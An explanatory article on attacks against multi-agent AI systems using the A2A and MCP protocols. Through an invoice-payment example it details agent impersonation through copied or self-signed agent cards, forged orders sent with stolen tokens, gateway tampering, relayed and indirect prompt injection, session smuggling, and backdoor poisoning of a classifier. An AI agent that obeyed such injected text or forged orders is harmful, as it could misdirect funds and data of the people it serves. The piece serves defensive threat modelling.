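# Agent impersonation and forged messages in multi-agent AI systems, and how they differ from attacks on the machine-learning pipeline

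## Agents, orchestrators and the messages between them

Agent impersonation and message forgery are attacks on multi-agent AI systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and send one another instructions and results. An attacker who poses as one of the agents, or writes a message in its name, can try to make the others disclose data or move money, even when every model works as its developers intended. Earlier work on machine-learning security dealt mostly with the model, its training data and the interface that serves its answers. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, initially focused on the same targets. MITRE has added many agent-related techniques since October 2025, so the current entries need checking to see whether the catalogue still omits false messages between agents.

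An agent here is a language model with instructions, tools and permissions that carries out tasks in several steps. The tools are functions that the surrounding program runs at the model's request. For example, the model writes a request to search a mailbox, the program runs the search and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and collects their results. It may be a language model that chooses which agent to call, or ordinary code that calls them in a fixed order. A peer is any agent in the system other than the one receiving the message.

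Suppose a clerk at a small company asks the orchestrator to pay the invoices due this week. The orchestrator passes the files to an invoice reader, an agent that can open documents and do little else, which returns the supplier's name, amount, account number and due date for each. The orchestrator then sends an order to a payment agent, which has access to the company's bank account but never opens an invoice. This division of labour is sensible because it keeps strangers' documents away from the agent that can spend money, but it also means that the payment agent has only the message it receives to rely on.

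### How a message reaches a model

A language model takes in one sequence of text, its context, and produces a continuation. The payment agent's context might begin with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the banking tools, followed by the orchestrator's order and then the bank's reply to a balance query. The program around the model joins these pieces before each step, so text from the user, tools and other agents all ends up in the same sequence.

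The program separates the pieces with special symbols that show where the developer's instructions stop and where a user's turn or a tool's result starts. Developers train models to give some of these slots more weight than others. But the symbols are still part of the sequence, and they distinguish only kinds of slot, not individual authors. A peer's message commonly goes into the slot for user text or tool results. If the peer's name appears at all, it is just a few more words in that slot, such as a heading, a name followed by a colon, or a field in a block of structured data.

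Ordinary banking software can keep the caller's identity in a variable that the text of a request cannot change. In a model's context, the sender's name and the message are both text, and only wording and formatting show who said what. A message that imitates the heading naming its sender can therefore look much like a real heading. How often this fools a given model has to be tested by experiment. The surrounding program is better placed to stop such a message, because it can check the message and discard it before the text enters the context.

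### Agents in one program and agents on separate servers

In the simpler setting, all the agents run inside one program. The orchestrator's code calls the invoice reader much like any other function, gets a string back, and adds it to the payment agent's context or to a conversation log that every agent reads. The "sender" may be only a name that the code attaches. One framework's documentation, hosted on Mintlify, includes a sample message with a role, some content, a few identifiers and a block of metadata. The only indication of the message's origin is the word "gateway" in a metadata entry called "source", and nothing else in the sample ties that word to the component that wrote it.

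If the program's own code sets the sender label, and no outsider can run code in the program, the label is as reliable as the program. It becomes unreliable when text from a model or a document can appear where the label belongs, or when a developer plugs in someone else's agent and lets it write to the shared log under any name.

In the other setting, the agents run on separate servers, perhaps at separate companies, and their messages cross a network. A system can move from one setting to the other as it grows. Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant from several specialist agents running in one process and later had to move three of them out, as it recounts in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon's engineers connected the three through A2A instead of writing a separate interface for each.

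A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is an open protocol by which agents find one another and exchange tasks and messages. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, breaks an exchange into five steps, which are easy to follow if the payment agent belongs to an outside payment provider:

1. The orchestrator fetches the payment agent's agent card, normally from a fixed path on the provider's web domain. It can also get the card from a private registry, or a developer can configure it by hand.
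2. It reads the card, a structured document in which the agent states its name, its abilities, its address and its login requirements.
3. It logs in by one of the methods on the card and sends a message.
4. The payment agent either answers at once or opens a task, a unit of work with its own identifier. The task moves through fixed states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed", and it can pause until the orchestrator supplies more information or further credentials.
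5. The result comes back as what A2A calls an artifact, here perhaps a receipt.

As Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, an orchestrator that can choose among several agents reads the list of skills on each agent's card to decide which one gets the work. The card is public, while the address that accepts tasks normally requires a login. The agent itself is opaque to the orchestrator, which gets the card, a task identifier, the states the task passes through and the final result, but cannot inspect the agent's model, memory, tools or plan. If an invoice-reading agent at another firm returns an account number, A2A does not let the orchestrator see how the agent arrived at it.

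An A2A message has no field reserved for the sender's name. *A2A.Message (A2A v0.2.0)*, the HexDocs documentation for an Elixir library, lists the fields: a role, the content parts, identifiers for the message, the task and the conversation, and two open-ended blocks for metadata and extensions. The role can only be "user" or "agent", which shows which side of the conversation wrote the message. A payment order from the orchestrator therefore carries the role "user", as would the same order from any other client, human or not.

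The sender's identity is checked at login, which happens one layer down, in the web connection that carries the message. In Ghumare's sample notification, sent from the agent doing the work to the client that asked for it, the access token is in a header of the web request, and the body contains only the identifiers and the new state of the task. Ghumare adds that the receiver must check that it created the task. A developer who wants the payment agent's model to take the verified sender into account has to copy the sender's identity from the connection into the context, or act on it in code before the model runs.

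The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents. An MCP server offers functions that the model can call, read-only data and reusable prompt templates, according to Tamasevicius's *A2A vs. MCP*, a guide from a company that sells such a server. In the accounts office, the orchestrator could reach the payment agent over A2A, and the payment agent could then call the bank's transfer function over MCP. Many systems will use both protocols, and hostile text can enter through either.

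Google announced A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took it on that June. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that also looks after MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. That figure is not a count of working installations, but the article does name some, such as Huawei's, which uses A2A between the assistant in its operating system and the agents inside individual apps. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026 and added signed agent cards, which let a client check a card's origin cryptographically. According to Rijo, the stable version as of November 2026 is 1.0.1, and 1.1 is a release candidate.

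Agents exchanged messages long before language models, in languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, which relied on a fixed set of message types and a vocabulary that both sides had to share. An A2A message can contain ordinary prose, which makes it far easier to connect agents that were built independently but also lets a sender put an instruction where the receiver expected only data.

### Checking the sender and checking the request

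Authentication means checking who sent a message. The payment agent authenticates the orchestrator if it accepts an order only when the connection carries a valid token issued to the orchestrator. Authorisation means checking whether that sender may have this action done for this user and this task. If the invoice reader logs in to the payment agent with valid credentials and asks for a transfer, authentication succeeds, but the payment agent should still refuse because permission to read invoices doesn't cover transfers. A2A's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a separate error for each failure: "unauthenticated" when a request lacks valid credentials, and "permission denied" when the caller may not perform the operation.

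The words "for this user and this task" matter because an agent nearly always acts for somebody else. Eon's engineers found in production that A2A does not carry the identity of the person who asked the question, or enough of the answer's provenance for a second person to check it. They would still choose the protocol again. In the accounts office, the payment agent could establish that the orchestrator was calling, but it could not determine from A2A alone whether the request came from the clerk or from a trainee with no authority over the account.

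Prompt injection, a different kind of weakness, uses text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. A supplier's invoice might contain a sentence, in print too small for a person to notice, telling whatever model processes the file to report a different account number from the one on the page. The injection works if the invoice reader follows that sentence instead of extracting what the document contains. A fraudulent invoice with the thief's account number printed in the usual place is not prompt injection, even though the money may end up in the same account, because the agent copied the false data correctly. The remedy in that case is to compare the number with the supplier's records, as accounts departments have always done.

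The ML pipeline runs from the training data, through training and the finished model, to the interface that serves the model's outputs. An attacker could attack the pipeline by adding doctored invoices to the training data so that the finished model misreads one supplier's account number. The model would have this flaw before any agent sent a message, and would still have it in a system with only one agent. By contrast, an attacker can send a false payment order without changing the model.

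### Four cases

With the accounts office in place, four attacks that people easily run together come apart.

- Impersonation: the attacker sets up a program of his own, and the orchestrator accepts it as the invoice reader and sends it the company's files.
- Forged message: the payment agent receives an order attributed to the orchestrator, which the orchestrator never sent.
- Tampered message: the invoice reader sends a correct report, and somebody changes the account number before the report reaches the orchestrator.
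- Relayed injection: hostile text in an invoice misleads the genuine invoice reader, which passes the attacker's instructions on to the orchestrator under its own valid identity.

Real attacks can combine impersonation, forgery and tampering. A program that passes for the invoice reader will send messages in the invoice reader's name, so impersonation usually involves forgery. But forgery does not require impersonation in this sense. In a single program with a shared log, an attacker may only need to add one entry under the wrong name, without a component that answers questions or keeps up the pretence. Tampering requires a position between sender and receiver, or access to a place where messages wait, such as a queue or the shared log.

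In impersonation and forgery, the sender is not who the receiver takes it to be, and in tampering, the content is not what the sender wrote. Sufficiently good checks on identity and message integrity can detect all of these attacks. In a relayed injection, however, the invoice reader is the real sender and its text arrives unchanged, so both checks pass. If the orchestrator then orders the payment, its own message to the payment agent will also be genuine.

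## How impersonation and forgery work in agent protocols

Identity and integrity checks can catch impersonation, forgery and tampering, but only if someone performs them. For agents on separate servers, the rules about who must check what are public. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (version 1.0.0, March 2026) grades its rules with three words: MUST for an absolute requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason, and MAY for an option. Most of the openings for attack described below exist because a check is only a SHOULD or a MAY, or because no rule covers it.

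Version 1.0.0 of A2A treats an agent much like any other business application and relies on ordinary web security. Suppose the accounts office rents its invoice reader and payment agent from outside firms, so every exchange crosses a network. The orchestrator is then the A2A client, and each rented agent is an A2A server.

### Finding the agent card

If the orchestrator fetches the card from the fixed path on the invoice firm's domain, the connection gives some assurance of the card's origin. A server that uses TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, presents a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms that the holder controls that domain name. The card therefore came from whoever runs the domain. A card from a registry, or from a file that a colleague passed on, has no such link to its owner. A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare points out, so companies with many agents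 have to build or buy one. The registry's operator decides how carefully to vet the entries.

Everything in the card is self-description, so a thief can copy the invoice firm's name, logo and list of skills and change only the address to which clients send their tasks. Ghumare calls this trick "shadowing" in a summary of *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a review of A2A by the security company Palo Alto Networks. An address on an unfamiliar domain doesn't reliably expose the copy, because genuine cards have such addresses too. In the specification's sample card, the agent's address and the provider's website are on unrelated domains. Clients also cache cards to avoid repeated downloads, so a false card can keep directing tasks for a while after the registry has deleted it.

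The main defence is a signature on the card. The specification fixes how to make one:

1. The owner's software removes the signature field and most fields that only hold default values.
2. It writes what remains in a canonical form, with the fields in a set order and no spare spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
3. It signs those bytes with the owner's private key and attaches the result, together with an identifier for the key and, if the owner wishes, a web address where clients can find the matching public key.

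The client repeats the first two steps on the card it received and checks the signature with the public key. If an attacker has changed even one letter of the agent's address, the check fails.

Owners can choose whether to sign their cards, and clients are advised, but not required, to verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Someone who can alter a card can therefore also delete its signature, and a client that verifies signatures only when they are present will treat the altered card as an ordinary unsigned one. The official Python library's verification function prevents this by raising an error when a signature is missing, but the developer must first connect the function to the client.

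A thief can also sign the false card himself. He makes his own key pair, signs the card with it, and puts the address of his public key in the signature block. The signature passes the check, which establishes only that the holder of that key signed the card. To confirm that the holder is the invoice firm, the orchestrator needs a list of keys it already trusts, but the specification makes such a list optional. Ghumare also distinguishes a card's integrity from its owner's identity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* presents signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification", but they verify identity only for a client that has a record of who owns the key.

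Some frameworks check more than the card the client has just downloaded. The *card signing* documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, describes a client that also checks cards from a registry or a cache, and the fuller "extended" card that some agents show after login, once a developer has given it a verifier. A card needs only one valid signature to pass, so that an owner can publish signatures from an old and a new key during a changeover. A thief who has stolen the old key can therefore sign forged cards that pass until clients stop trusting that key.

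### Choosing an agent

If the orchestrator finds several cards that offer invoice reading, it has to pick one. A2A describes a skill in ordinary language, with a name, some tags and a few examples, and has no formal vocabulary for what the agent can do. Ghumare notes that a model or the developer's own routing table therefore has to match the task to an agent.

The simplest way to exploit this is to exaggerate. A thief can describe his agent as the most accurate reader of invoices in every language, and A2A doesn't test the description. This isn't strictly impersonation, because the orchestrator has correctly identified the agent it chose, but it still sends the files to the thief. A signature doesn't help, because the thief really did write the card.

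An attacker can also choose a name that displaces a genuine agent. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes names that differ from a trusted one by a typo, and names that mean the same thing in other words. Ordinary software treats different strings as different names, but a model that matches by meaning may treat near-synonyms as equivalent, or even rank the newcomer above the established agent. The paper also calls this shadowing, so in the literature the word can mean either a copied card with a new address or a similar name that draws work away from the genuine agent.

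A card can do damage even if the orchestrator never picks it. To compare candidates, the orchestrator puts their descriptions into the model's context, where a malicious description can act as a prompt injection before anyone has authenticated. According to Ghumare, Palo Alto Networks calls this context poisoning.

A routing table that a person maintains removes most of these openings, but developers lose the flexibility for which many of them adopt A2A. It does not prevent what Budzyn and colleagues call a rug pull, in which the attacker supplies a useful agent, waits for approval, and later changes its behavior. They advise pinning an approved version by its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does). With a rented agent, the company can pin the card, but the program behind it runs on someone else's server and can change without the card changing.

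### Logging in

Next the orchestrator connects to the address on the card. Production systems MUST encrypt the connection. The client SHOULD verify the server's certificate, which makes the check a recommendation, though every web browser does it by default. If the client skips it, someone on the network path can impersonate the invoice firm, read the files and send back anything. The check confirms that the orchestrator has reached the domain named on the card, but a thief can get a valid certificate for a look-alike domain.

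An A2A server MUST authenticate every request. The specification supports API keys, standard HTTP authentication headers, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, without recommending one over another. The client obtains its credentials outside A2A. These methods differ considerably in what they prove. An API key is a shared secret. OAuth commonly issues a bearer token, which admits whoever presents it. In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key without sending that key over the network.

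Budzyn and colleagues argue that agents should use mutual TLS, because ordinary TLS authenticates only the server and leaves the client to identify itself with credentials that a thief can steal and reuse. This matters more when the orchestrator has accepted a false card. The client sends its credentials with every request, so an orchestrator that looks up its token by the agent's name will send the token meant for the invoice reader to the thief's server in its first message. The thief can then log in to the real invoice reader as the orchestrator and send it forged messages.

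An attacker may also try to downgrade two agents to an older version of the protocol. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, listed such downgrades shortly after Google announced A2A and rated them unlikely. In A2A version 1.0.0, a server treats a request without a version header as version 0.3. The specification advises developers whose clients need newer features to turn off automatic fallback. An outsider can't remove the header from an encrypted connection, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic could.

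### Opening a task and adding to it

The orchestrator's first message usually opens a task. When Huang and Habler described the protocol in April 2025, the client supplied the task's identifier. Under version 1.0.0, the server generates it, and any task identifier in a message must refer to an existing task. A caller can no longer choose an identifier in the hope of colliding with someone else's task.

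An attacker can still try to reuse a task identifier. Identifiers appear in logs, error reports and notifications, and they were not designed as passwords. If the payment agent accepted a task identifier as sufficient proof, anyone who had seen one could add a "correction" to a payment that was waiting for more information. The A2A Protocol specification requires the server to check authorisation on every operation and show a client only the tasks it has access to, but each agent's developer decides what counts as access. If the developer lets everyone at the customer's company see all of that company's tasks, a trainee's agent could continue the finance director's payment without breaking any A2A rule.

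A second identifier, the context identifier, groups the tasks of one conversation. It needs at least as much care, because new tasks can inherit material from earlier ones in the same context, and the specification encourages agents to use it. A server may also accept a context identifier that the client made up. The general rule on authorisation applies to contexts too, but the more detailed list of checks covers only operations on tasks. A developer who follows that list could overlook the risk of a stranger opening a new task in someone else's conversation.

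The specification's rules on error messages are inconsistent. Servers MUST NOT reveal that a forbidden task exists, and SHOULD give the same "not found" reply whether a task is missing or off limits. Elsewhere, the specification gives an attempt to open another user's task as an example of a "forbidden" error. A developer who copied that example would let an attacker discover which task identifiers are real by trying them one at a time. An attacker with a stolen token may not need to guess, because version 1.0 added an operation that lists every task the caller is allowed to see.

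The remote agent can also be the attacker. Partway through a job, it may slip extra instructions into an open conversation, an attack known as session smuggling. It can also ask for more access. A2A has a task state for when an agent needs a credential or a person's approval before it can continue. The orchestrator may handle the request or pass it up to whoever gave it the work, so a request from a false invoice reader might reach the clerk looking like an ordinary step in a job she started. Agents SHOULD receive such credentials through a separate secure channel, because every agent along the chain can read what the messages contain. Ghumare, who read the specification in August 2026, also cites a rule that this task state authorises nothing by itself. The 1.0.0 text has no such rule, so a later revision probably added it.

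### Replay and alteration of messages

Replay means sending a genuine message a second time. Suppose the orchestrator orders a transfer of 4,800 euros to a supplier, and the payment agent carries it out. If the same order arrives again a week later, its contents are still authentic. TLS prevents an eavesdropper from replaying recorded encrypted traffic, but it does not stop someone who finds the full request in a server log, or who has a stolen token and a copy of the text.

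Each message has its own identifier, which agents may use to detect duplicates but don't have to. This check helps with accidental duplicates, such as when a client resends an order after a timeout. It does little against an attacker who can send his own requests, because no signature ties the identifier to the text, so he can resend an old message with a new identifier. The message also has no field for the time it was sent or for an expiry date. Huang and Habler recommended time-stamped signatures, which would let the payment agent reject an old order even if it had a new identifier.

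An intermediary can alter messages because TLS protects each connection separately. Large installations often put a gateway or load balancer in front of their servers. It may decrypt incoming traffic, inspect it, and forward it over a new connection. Whoever controls the gateway can change an account number before forwarding the message, even though both connections are properly encrypted. Whoever controls a queue where messages wait to be processed can alter them too.

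A signature made by the sender and checked by the final recipient would expose the change. Huang and Habler asked for signatures on all A2A messages in April 2025, but A2A version 1.0.0 defines a signature format only for agent cards, not for messages or results. Two companies can agree on their own format or use an add-on. JACS's *A2A Quickstart* describes an add-on that signs results by adding its own fields, which ordinary A2A clients are expected to ignore. Those clients get no protection from the signature, so both ends have to take part. Budzyn and colleagues propose a signed envelope that stays around the content across several hops, but it is part of a research design, not the protocol that companies are now installing.

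Signed envelopes also cannot show whether an agent correctly used a message it received. When the orchestrator reads the invoice reader's report and writes a payment order based on it, the order is a new message with a new author. The invoice reader's signature authenticates the report but not the orchestrator's interpretation of it.

### Returning results

The orchestrator can ask for the result at intervals, or keep a connection open and receive updates as they occur. In both cases the orchestrator opened the connection, so the identity it checked at the start still applies. For a long task, it can instead give the agent a web address to call when something changes, a method known in A2A as a push notification. Calls to that address could come from anyone, so the orchestrator needs a way to tell which ones come from the invoice reader.

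Version 1.0.0 gives inconsistent instructions on this point. In the passage that defines the notification's format, the client MUST check that the task is one it expects and SHOULD take measures to verify the source. In the later chapter on security, the client MUST instead validate the credentials that come with the notification and SHOULD check the task. A developer who reads only the first passage may build a receiver that accepts a forged "completed" notice from anyone who knows a current task identifier. Ghumare advises using a separate secret for each registered address and changing it regularly.

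An agent may return a link to its result instead of the result itself. In one of the specification's examples, an agent processes a picture and returns the address of a file in cloud storage, without a checksum. Someone who can write to that storage can replace the file after the agent has finished, and the client would have no way to tell.

### What version 1.0.0 requires

This table sets out the rules that bear most directly on false identities and altered messages.

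| Matter | MUST | SHOULD | Optional or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | HTTPS or TLS in production | Use modern settings, with TLS 1.3 or later recommended | |
| Identity of the agent called | | Client verifies the TLS certificate | Linking a domain to a particular company |
| Identity of the caller | Server authenticates every request | Developers rotate credentials periodically | Choice of login method |
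| Authorisation | Server checks every operation | Developer documents the access policy | The policy itself |
| Agent card | Server makes one available | Client verifies at least one signature | Signing the card; keeping a list of trusted keys |
| Messages and results | Agent validates its input | | Signatures, for which no format exists |
| Repeated messages | | | Detecting duplicates by message identifier |
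| Push notifications | Agent sends credentials; client validates them (security chapter) | Separate token for each registration | |

A developer can make an A2A system much stricter by using mutual TLS, rejecting unsigned agent cards and accepting only keys on an approved list, but can also follow every MUST in the specification and still send files to an agent whose card nobody has verified. A product's support for A2A is therefore weak evidence that it checks the identity of other agents.

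### Role labels inside one program

When all the agents run in one program, there is no card to verify and no login. Budzyn and colleagues mention such systems briefly, noting that some security measures may be redundant in them, but assume a network for the rest of their paper. A role label, the name that the framework attaches to each message, often takes the place of identity.

If a component can choose its own name, the name doesn't prove its identity. The framework's code can prevent this problem by setting the name according to which component made the call and ignoring any name the component supplies.

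A framework can also store the sender names correctly but lose the distinction between senders when it joins the log into one transcript for the model. If the invoice reader's answer contains a line formatted like the start of a new entry, the log still holds one message from the invoice reader, but the model receives what looks like two messages, the second from the orchestrator. An investigator who later reads the log might not notice the forgery, because the sender names there are correct. To prevent this, the program has to encode each answer so that it cannot imitate the boundary between entries. The code that releases a payment should also take the sender's name from the log, never from the transcript.

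Signatures add little protection here because agents in one process generally share its memory, so hostile code that can forge a label can probably read a signing key too. For agents that only produce text, the simpler checks above are enough to establish which agent wrote what.

The problem also occurs after a proper A2A login if the developer passes the model only the role "user" and leaves out the sender that the server verified. If an order contains a statement that the finance director has approved it, the model receives that statement as part of the same text as the rest of the order.

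### The invoice example, attack by attack

**Impersonation.** The thief registers a domain that resembles the invoice firm's, copies the firm's card, replaces the address, and signs the card with his own key. He then gets it into the catalogue that the orchestrator searches. The orchestrator checks the signature and the certificate for his domain, finds both valid, and sends him this week's invoices. He returns a table in which one account number is his own. The orchestrator did not compare the signing key, or at least the domain, with a list of suppliers the company has approved. Version 1.0.0 permits that check but does not require it.

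**Forgery.** The thief finds the orchestrator's bearer token in a log file and uses it to send the payment agent a forged order. The server authenticates the request, as it must, and finds the token valid, but it does not check whether the caller is the program to which the token was issued. Mutual TLS would have required the caller to prove that it held the orchestrator's private key. In the single-program version of the office, the thief needs no token. He needs only a plug-in that can write to the log under the orchestrator's name, because the framework does not control who uses that name.

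**Tampering.** This time the genuine invoice reader sends a correct report over an encrypted connection. A gateway at the edge of the company's network decrypts it, and an intruder who controls the gateway changes one account number before passing it on. The orchestrator can't detect the change because it has nothing from the invoice reader to compare the text against. It could detect the change if the invoice reader signed the report and the orchestrator verified the signature, but A2A version 1.0.0 doesn't define a feature for this, so the developer would have to add the check separately.

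In all three cases, comparing the account number with the supplier's records before paying would have stopped the theft, whatever the protocol did.

Reading a specification in this way shows which attacks its rules permit, but not how many installations leave out the optional checks or how often a model acts on a false message that reaches it. Huang and Habler rate the likelihood of each threat (medium for impersonation, high for hostile content in messages), but these are expert judgements made within weeks of the protocol's announcement. The wider literature has a similar weakness. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), which counts message injection and impersonation as a new channel of attack in multi-agent systems, scored 85 papers on agent security from 0 to 5 for quality. The papers averaged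 4.1 for a clear account of the threat and 2.9 for real-world applicability. Success rates have to come from attacks on running systems, such as those in A2ASecBench, a set of tests built for this protocol.

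## How these attacks differ from attacks on the machine-learning pipeline

The thefts in the invoice example relied on an unchecked signing key, a stolen token and an intruder at a gateway, while the models in the accounts office worked as their developers intended. Attacks on the ML pipeline instead exploit the way a model learns from data and applies what it has learned. NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes a widely used classification of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what he can control and how much he knows about the model.

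### Four attacks on the pipeline

Suppose the accounts office adds a classifier that sorts incoming invoices into "routine" and "needs review". The company trained it on several years of invoices that staff had labelled by hand.

In training-data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something false. A crude version lowers overall accuracy, which usually shows up in standard performance measures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for only a few chosen inputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training examples so that the trained model gives the answer he wants whenever the mark appears. He doesn't always need to control the labels, because in a "clean-label" attack someone else assigns them. An attacker may be able to poison text collected from the web by buying a domain that a public dataset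 links to and replacing its content.

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model. Given an invoice *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* that makes the model classify *x* + *δ* as "routine", while a person would still see the same invoice. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate which changes shift its output fastest. Other attackers can submit variants and observe the outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. These examples were made by simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. To defend against evasion, developers can train a model on adversarial examples with the correct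 labels, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its design or to build a copy that performs similarly. Researchers have recovered parts of commercial language models this way, including one layer of the network. Attackers often build a copy so that they can develop evasion attacks on it with full access and then use them on the original. Providers can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, but a determined attacker may get around both measures.

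In the remaining attacks, the attacker infers facts about the training data. A model usually makes smaller errors on examples it trained on. In membership inference, the attacker measures the model's error on one record and concludes that the record was in the training set if the error is below a threshold. For the invoice classifier, this could reveal who the company's suppliers are. Other attacks estimate properties of the whole dataset, reconstruct individual records or get a language model to repeat text it has memorised. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the output, protects against membership inference but not extraction.

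### What the NIST edition covers on agents

In a two-paragraph section on agents, Vassilev and colleagues write that agents share the weaknesses of the generative models inside them, above all prompt injection, and that the consequences are worse because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. They distinguish direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants text in a document, web page or other resource that the model will read. They describe research on agent security as still at an early stage. Their classification has no category for agents with false identities or for false messages between agents.

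NIST published this edition of AI 100-2 in March 2025, a month before Google announced A2A, which partly explains the omission. The main reason is probably scope, because AI 100-2 leaves attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks, such as the theft of an access token, to other catalogues. We can therefore infer little from the omission about how serious NIST considers false messages to be. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for information on agent security in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. The notice lists AI 100-2 as a resource on adversarial machine learning "generally".

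### The attacks side by side

This table compares the pipeline attacks with the four cases from the accounts office.

| Attack | Target | Access the attacker needs | Property that fails | Where traces appear | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | What the model learns | Some of the training data | The model's behaviour | Training set; wrong answers on particular inputs | Whoever trains the model |
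| Evasion | One decision by the finished model | A way to submit inputs; knowledge of the model helps | The model's behaviour | The input itself; sometimes a run of similar queries | Whoever trains the model |
| Model extraction | The model's design and parameters | Queries, often many | Confidentiality of the model | Query logs | Whoever runs the interface |
| Inference about training data | Records in the training set | Queries; some versions need the model itself | Confidentiality of the data | Query logs, if anywhere | Whoever trains the model |
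| Impersonation | The link between a name and an agent | A registry entry, a look-alike domain or an unchecked connection | Origin of the messages | Agent cards, certificates, connection logs | The client's developer; the registry's operator |
| Forged message | The receiver's trust in a sender | A stolen credential, or write access to a shared log | Origin and authority of the message | An order that is missing from the supposed sender's records | The receiving agent's operator; the framework's developer |
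| Tampered message | Content on its way | Control of a gateway, queue or log | Integrity of the content | A difference between the sender's copy and the receiver's | Both ends, by signing and checking |
| Relayed injection | A genuine agent that reads hostile text | A way to submit a document | The model's behaviour, then the authority of the request | The document and the agent's output; login records look normal | The model's developer in part; the operator by limiting permissions |

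Extraction and inference attacks breach confidentiality. An attacker can learn a model's design or training data even when the model answers every query as intended, so these attacks don't fit a simple division between faulty models and false messages.

Relayed injection and evasion require the same access, because anyone who can send the company an invoice can attempt either. Impersonation, forgery and tampering require access to something else, such as a registry, a credential or a point on the network. The last column matters most when a company rents its agents. The customer can't retrain the invoice firm's model if the model has learned something false, but can revoke a token or draw up a list of trusted keys on its own.

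### Two wrong payments

Suppose the company retrains its classifier every quarter on the invoices it has processed. A thief sets himself up as a small supplier and sends a series of low-value invoices with an unusual mark in the footer. The invoices are harmless, so staff label them "routine", and the next version of the classifier learns to associate the mark with that label. He then sends a marked invoice for 40,000 euros for goods he never supplied. The classifier reports it as routine, the orchestrator orders the payment, and the payment agent makes it.

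Every message in this chain is genuine. A signature on the classifier's report would only have proved that the classifier made the mistake. New tokens and mutual TLS would not fix the classifier. The company has to find the marked invoices, remove them and retrain the classifier, because retraining on the same files would reproduce the fault. Retraining only the model's last few layers on clean data may not be enough, as Vassilev and colleagues note that some backdoors survive it.

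Now suppose the classifier works correctly. It labels the invoice "needs review", and the orchestrator holds the invoice. But the thief has stolen the orchestrator's token and uses it to send the payment agent a message in the orchestrator's name saying the invoice is approved. The payment agent pays. Retraining the classifier would not help, because it labeled the invoice correctly and the thief bypassed it. The company has to revoke the token and switch to mutual TLS.

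Better training can't teach the payment agent to recognise a forged order that matches a genuine one character for character when everything else in the context is also the same. The model receives identical input in both cases, so it pays with the same probability. If it pays 99 per cent of such genuine orders, it will also pay 99 per cent of the forgeries, and any training that lowers one rate lowers the other. To tell forged orders from genuine ones, the system needs information that the text doesn't contain, such as proof of who opened the connection.

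Requiring every large payment to match a purchase order would have blocked both thefts, but the classifier would still have had its backdoor and the thief would still have had the stolen token.

### Cases near the boundary

Real forgeries usually differ from genuine messages in some detail or don't quite fit the context. The payment agent may notice that the amount is unusual, or that nobody has mentioned this supplier before, and ask for confirmation. A forged message succeeds only if the receiver acts on it, so its success rate depends partly on the model. The attacker doesn't need prompt injection if the agent will follow a plain order, but he can add text designed to override the agent's standing instructions. The attack then combines impersonation with prompt injection, and both kinds of repair are relevant.

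Relayed injection is by definition a form of prompt injection. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a closely related attack called "self-propagating injections". In their example, a malicious email causes the model in an email program to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. Those emails do come from the user's account, just as the report the orchestrator receives does come from the invoice reader.

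In a multi-agent system, the next recipient may also have more power than the agent that read the hostile text. The invoice reader can't make payments, but its report reaches an orchestrator that can order them. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Perplexity (2026), a company that runs agents for businesses and consumers, particularly emphasizes this problem in its reply to NIST's request.

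In the NIST edition, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume prompt injection will sometimes succeed and use several models with different permissions, as the accounts office already does. A relayed injection bypasses this separation if the invoice reader can send free text. Vassilev and colleagues also suggest that models handle untrusted material only through well-defined interfaces. If the invoice reader could return only a supplier, an amount, an account number and a date, it could not relay a planted instruction, though it could still relay a false account number.

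A poisoned tool description is harder to classify. The descriptions of the banking tools in the payment agent's context may come from an MCP server that another company runs. An attacker who can write or edit a description can add instructions for the model. Despite the name, the attack doesn't change the training data or the model's parameters. It works by indirect prompt injection. But the description affects every task until somebody removes it, much like a fault the model has learned, and it arrives through the software supply chain.

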